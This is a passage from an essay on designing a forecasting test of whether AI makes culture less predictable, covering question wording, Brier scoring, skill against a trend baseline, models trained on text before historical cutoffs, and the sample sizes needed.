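A useful test would ask about customs and beliefs, with questions fixed before anyone knows the answers. The wording needs as much care as the Millennium question did. About two-thirds of the experts on the panel expect AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next twenty years, but nobody can score that until someone chooses a measure. The "rapid" scenario for 2030 in *Introducing LEAP*, to which experts gave an average of 23 percent, has a different problem because it includes both Pulitzer-worthy novels and years of research finished in days or weeks. If the research speeds up and the novels stay mediocre, people will disagree about whether the scenario came true.

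Better questions would name one quantity and one source. For example, will more than half of Americans under 35 say in a particular 2031 survey that they belong to a religion? Will a fully AI-generated song be among that year's ten most streamed? The organizers should draw most topics at random from long-running surveys. If they chose only topics they expected AI to disturb, forecasts would look less accurate than they are for culture as a whole.

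The Brier rule would score each answer by the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. The superforecasters' 2.3 percent for the Olympiad medal earns

(0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95

That is almost four times the 0.25 for answering 50 percent. Some questions are easier than others, so the organizers should also score a simple rule that extends past trends, and measure skill against it:

skill = 1 − (forecasters' average score / trend rule's average score)

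If the forecasters average 0.15 and the rule averages 0.20, the forecasters' skill is 0.25. If AI were making culture harder to predict, both averages should get worse over time. If AI were only breaking old trends, and alert people could see this happening, the rule's average would get worse while the forecasters' skill rose.

To test whether AI is unique in making the future unpredictable, researchers would need comparable forecasts from the early years of television or the internet, and few people made any. AI may help. Hindustan Times describes how forecasting companies give their systems snapshots of past data to rerun predictions of events that have already happened. Researchers could train one model only on text from before 1950, another on text from before 1995 and a third on text from before 2023, and ask each the same kinds of questions about the following five, ten and twenty years.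 The models would need equal amounts of text, or those trained on older text might do worse simply because they had less of it. The text would also have to contain no information from after each cutoff, which is hard to guarantee when old documents carry modern notes and corrections.

The test would have to be large. If scores on single questions typically vary by 0.25 around their average, researchers would need about 310 independent questions on each of two technologies for a difference of 0.04 between them to be twice its standard error. Real questions are not independent, since one war or pandemic can upset dozens of forecasts at once, so the number needed would be higher.

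To separate AI's effects from other causes, researchers could compare places or age groups that use AI heavily with similar ones that use it little. If forecasts failed mainly among the heavy users, and heavy use of television or the internet showed no such pattern, that would support the claim that AI is unique in making culture unpredictable. The first forecasts made now could be checked in 2031, and the twenty-year forecasts in 2046, a year after Kurzweil's date for the singularity.
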